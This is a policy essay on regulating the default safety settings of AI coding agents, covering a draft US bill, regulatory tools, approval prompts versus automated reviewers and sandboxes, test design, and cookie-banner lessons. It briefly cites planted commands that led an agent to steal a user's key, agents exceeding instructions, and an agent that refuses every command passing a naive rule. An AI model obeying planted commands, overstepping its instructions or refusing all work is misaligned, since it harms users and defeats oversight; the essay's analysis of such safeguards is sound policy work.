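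For the agents it covers, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a June discussion draft, would replace many choices with fixed duties. An agent would have to protect the user's data, avoid foreseeable harm, stay within the user's reasonable expectations and keep records in real time. Providers couldn't escape these duties through a contract or "any form of user consent". This would be a major change from current terms of service, which make users responsible for what an agent does. A vendor could still choose its own settings, but if a weak default led to foreseeable harm, the vendor couldn't use the user's having clicked "accept" as a defense.

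The FTC could remove a provider from the register and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill leaves open who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. The standards the bill depends on are also incomplete. When the draft came out, Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* concluded that the bill's prerequisites were "not yet in place".

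### Five tools for changing a default

A government can require a specific setting, test what the product does, buy only products that meet its requirements, rely on certifiers, or make vendors disclose their defaults. Each gives vendors a different target, and liability after harm occurs adds a further incentive.

| Tool | What the vendor has to do | How a weak default could survive |
|---|---|---|
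| Prescribed setting | Ship with a named protection on | The protection works badly, or users turn it off |
| Test of outcomes | Reach a score for preventing harm | The test doesn't resemble real use |
| Government purchasing | Meet the government's terms to win its contracts | Other customers get a different version |
| Certification | Satisfy an approved assessor | The assessor checks paperwork or the strictest settings |
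| Disclosure | Publish its defaults or test results | Buyers don't read or understand them |

Prescribed settings work best when an inspector can check them easily and they are unlikely to go out of date. For agents, one suitable rule might be that if the user has turned on a sandbox and it cannot start, the agent must stop or get the user's explicit consent to continue. An inspector could test this in minutes by removing a component that the sandbox needs. A rule that a downloaded project can't weaken the user's protections would be similarly easy to check.

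Purchasing rules can take effect faster than general regulation, because a government doesn't need new power over the whole market to set terms for what it buys. The Cyber Resilience Act also lets public and private buyers demand stricter security than it requires. But a vendor can satisfy one large customer with a special configuration and leave the defaults unchanged for everyone else. A purchasing rule would help ordinary users more if it required vendors to include the same protections in the version those users get.

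Certification could spare buyers from examining each agent themselves. Under Warner's June draft, certification would create a presumption that the provider had complied, which the FTC could rebut. The draft excludes any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform. But a certifier could still get all its revenue from several agent providers, so it might have a reason to avoid displeasing them.

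Disclosure is the least intrusive tool, but it has to cover the right facts. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would make AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish reports on their models' risks and retain a licensed auditor, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such a report might not show customers whether an agent's sandbox is on. A short label could show that, along with whether commands can use the network and what happens if a protection fails. In the smart-speaker study, participants penalised a weak label more than a missing one. Vendors with weak defaults would therefore prefer to publish nothing, which is a reason to make the label compulsory.

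### Two rules applied to one coding agent

Suppose a regulator is choosing between two rules for the coding agent in the failing-test example. One requires it to ask permission before every command. The other requires it to block at least 85% of a test set of harmful actions. The table shows how four versions of the agent would do under each rule, using results from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands where they apply.

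| Version as shipped | "Ask before every command" | "Block 85% of harmful actions" |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts only | Passes | Passes if a prompt counts as a block; fails with real people, who refused 13.6% |
| Automatic review only | Fails | Passes, with 89% blocked |
| Sandbox with no network access and few prompts | Fails | Depends on whether the test counts commands that run or damage that results |
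| Refuses every command | Passes | Passes, with 100% blocked |

The first rule rewards a vendor for showing prompts, even if nobody reads them. It would ban the two middle versions, although each might have stopped the theft of the programmer's key. It also encourages the vendor to combine ten steps into one long script, which needs only one prompt but is much harder to read. A programmer could still save an allow-rule or switch to bypass mode, unless the regulator banned those too.

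In June 2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode. If the same share of users skipped every check and the rest refused dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers, prompts would stop about 10% of those commands. Automatic review would stop about 67% under the same assumption. The gap would probably be larger in practice, because automatic review seldom interrupts people and so gives them less reason to choose bypass mode. These estimates are rough, but they show why a rule should account for what users do after installation.

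The second rule lets the vendor choose a reviewer, a sandbox or something new. As written, however, an agent that refuses to work would also pass. The regulator would need to limit false alarms as well, for example by requiring the agent to allow at least 99% of harmless actions in the same test. It would also have to test the agent with its default settings. Otherwise a vendor could pass with an opt-in protection that most customers never turn on.

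The choice of test cases might matter more than the threshold. In the November study of ambiguous tasks, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of unauthorised actions when the tasks left out the relevant limits and 92% when they stated them. The same reviewer could therefore pass or fail depending on how clearly the test cases describe the user's wishes.

A small test can't settle a close result either. With 52 cases, like Anthropic's collection from March, a score of 83% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above or below 85%. With 1,053 cases, a score of 89% has a margin of about two points. The regulator would also have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly so that vendors couldn't tune an agent to the test.

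The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are even more cautious about current tests. They warn that results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". That is a good reason not to ban products over a single score yet. Publishing the results of several tests, including false alarms, would be a more sensible start.

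### Would a rule freeze a poor design?

A rule about agents could be out of date before it takes effect. If lawmakers had copied common practice in early 2026, they might have required approval prompts. By August, Anthropic had evidence that its automated reviewer caught many more dangerous commands than people did. Outdated rules can also persist. In 2017, NIST advised against making people change passwords at fixed intervals, because they tend to choose weaker ones, but many company policies and industry rules still required it for years.

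The usual reply is to regulate the result and let the vendor choose the method, as the Cyber Resilience Act mostly does. This avoids fixing a particular design in law, but nobody yet knows whether an agent with its sandbox off meets the Act's standard. Technical standards can supply the details and are easier to revise than laws. Lawmakers could also attach an expiry date to any setting they prescribe.

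### Lessons from cookie banners

EU privacy law generally requires websites to get consent before they track visitors with cookies, small files stored in the browser, so websites added consent banners. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different banner designs on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website and found that the banner's position and the choices it offered strongly affected what people did. It estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would allow tracking by outside companies for every purpose if sites left all the boxes unticked, as the law's principle of privacy by default suggests.

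Few sites made it that easy to refuse, and companies that profited from consent had designed their banners to get it. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined the most common banner systems on popular UK sites and found that only 11.8% of the sites met minimal legal requirements. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

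An agent vendor has a similar incentive if a prompt shifts responsibility to the user, and people already approve most dangerous commands. But the banners are evidence against requiring consent prompts, not against regulating defaults. The visitors in the German study would have had more privacy if tracking had stayed off and no banner had asked them about it. For agents, the equivalent is a boundary that stays in place during ordinary work, with prompts only for rare actions that the user can understand. Another approach is the non-waivable duties in Warner's bill, which would make a user's recorded approval less valuable to the vendor.

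### Small and open-source makers

Anthropic and OpenAI can afford lawyers, auditors and sandboxes for three operating systems. A small company may have to spend as much on an assessment, with far fewer customers to spread the cost over. Strict rules could therefore protect the largest vendors from competition.

The details of a law can make this worse. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act counts a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider. Read literally, it would make a hobbyist register with the FTC before her home-made shopping agent could use a large platform's interface. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it is still unclear whether a company that gives an open-source project only incidental support counts as its steward, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. A company that isn't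 sure whether it counts might stop helping.

The EU has reduced some of these burdens. Stewards face no fines, volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act, and a manufacturer can reuse a risk assessment for similar products.

Exempting free software altogether also has a drawback, because the exemption would cover agents like OpenClaw, which is free and open source and has thousands of exposed installations. A data leak does people the same harm whether or not the agent is free. Public money for shared sandboxes and test sets might be a better way to help small developers than an exemption, because they could then offer stronger defaults without building everything themselves.

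### The case for leaving it to the market

Some US politicians think new rules would do more harm than good. In September, American officials urged other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach, Axios reported. Even Lawler, a Republican who sponsors a bill on agents, warns against slowing down. He argues in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) that if the US holds back while other countries press ahead, the result will be "someone else's AI", not safer AI. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley has called for new regulation and for making companies liable for attacks by their agents, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

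Opponents of regulation have a good argument from the recent history of agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Zed all introduced broader protections without a legal requirement, in Anthropic's case within months. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on defaults will apply three years after the Act came into force. An early rule might have slowed those improvements by making vendors seek approval for each change.

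But the market moved quickly because those protections also reduced interruptions, which users wanted. The market gives vendors much less reason to adopt a protection that mainly helps strangers or loses them sales. AWS, for example, took years to extend its block on public storage to every new bucket. Waiting for the market makes most sense when vendors are competing on features that both remove a nuisance and make the agent safer. It makes less sense when a protection has worked for years, is still off by default and would mostly prevent losses to people who never chose the product.
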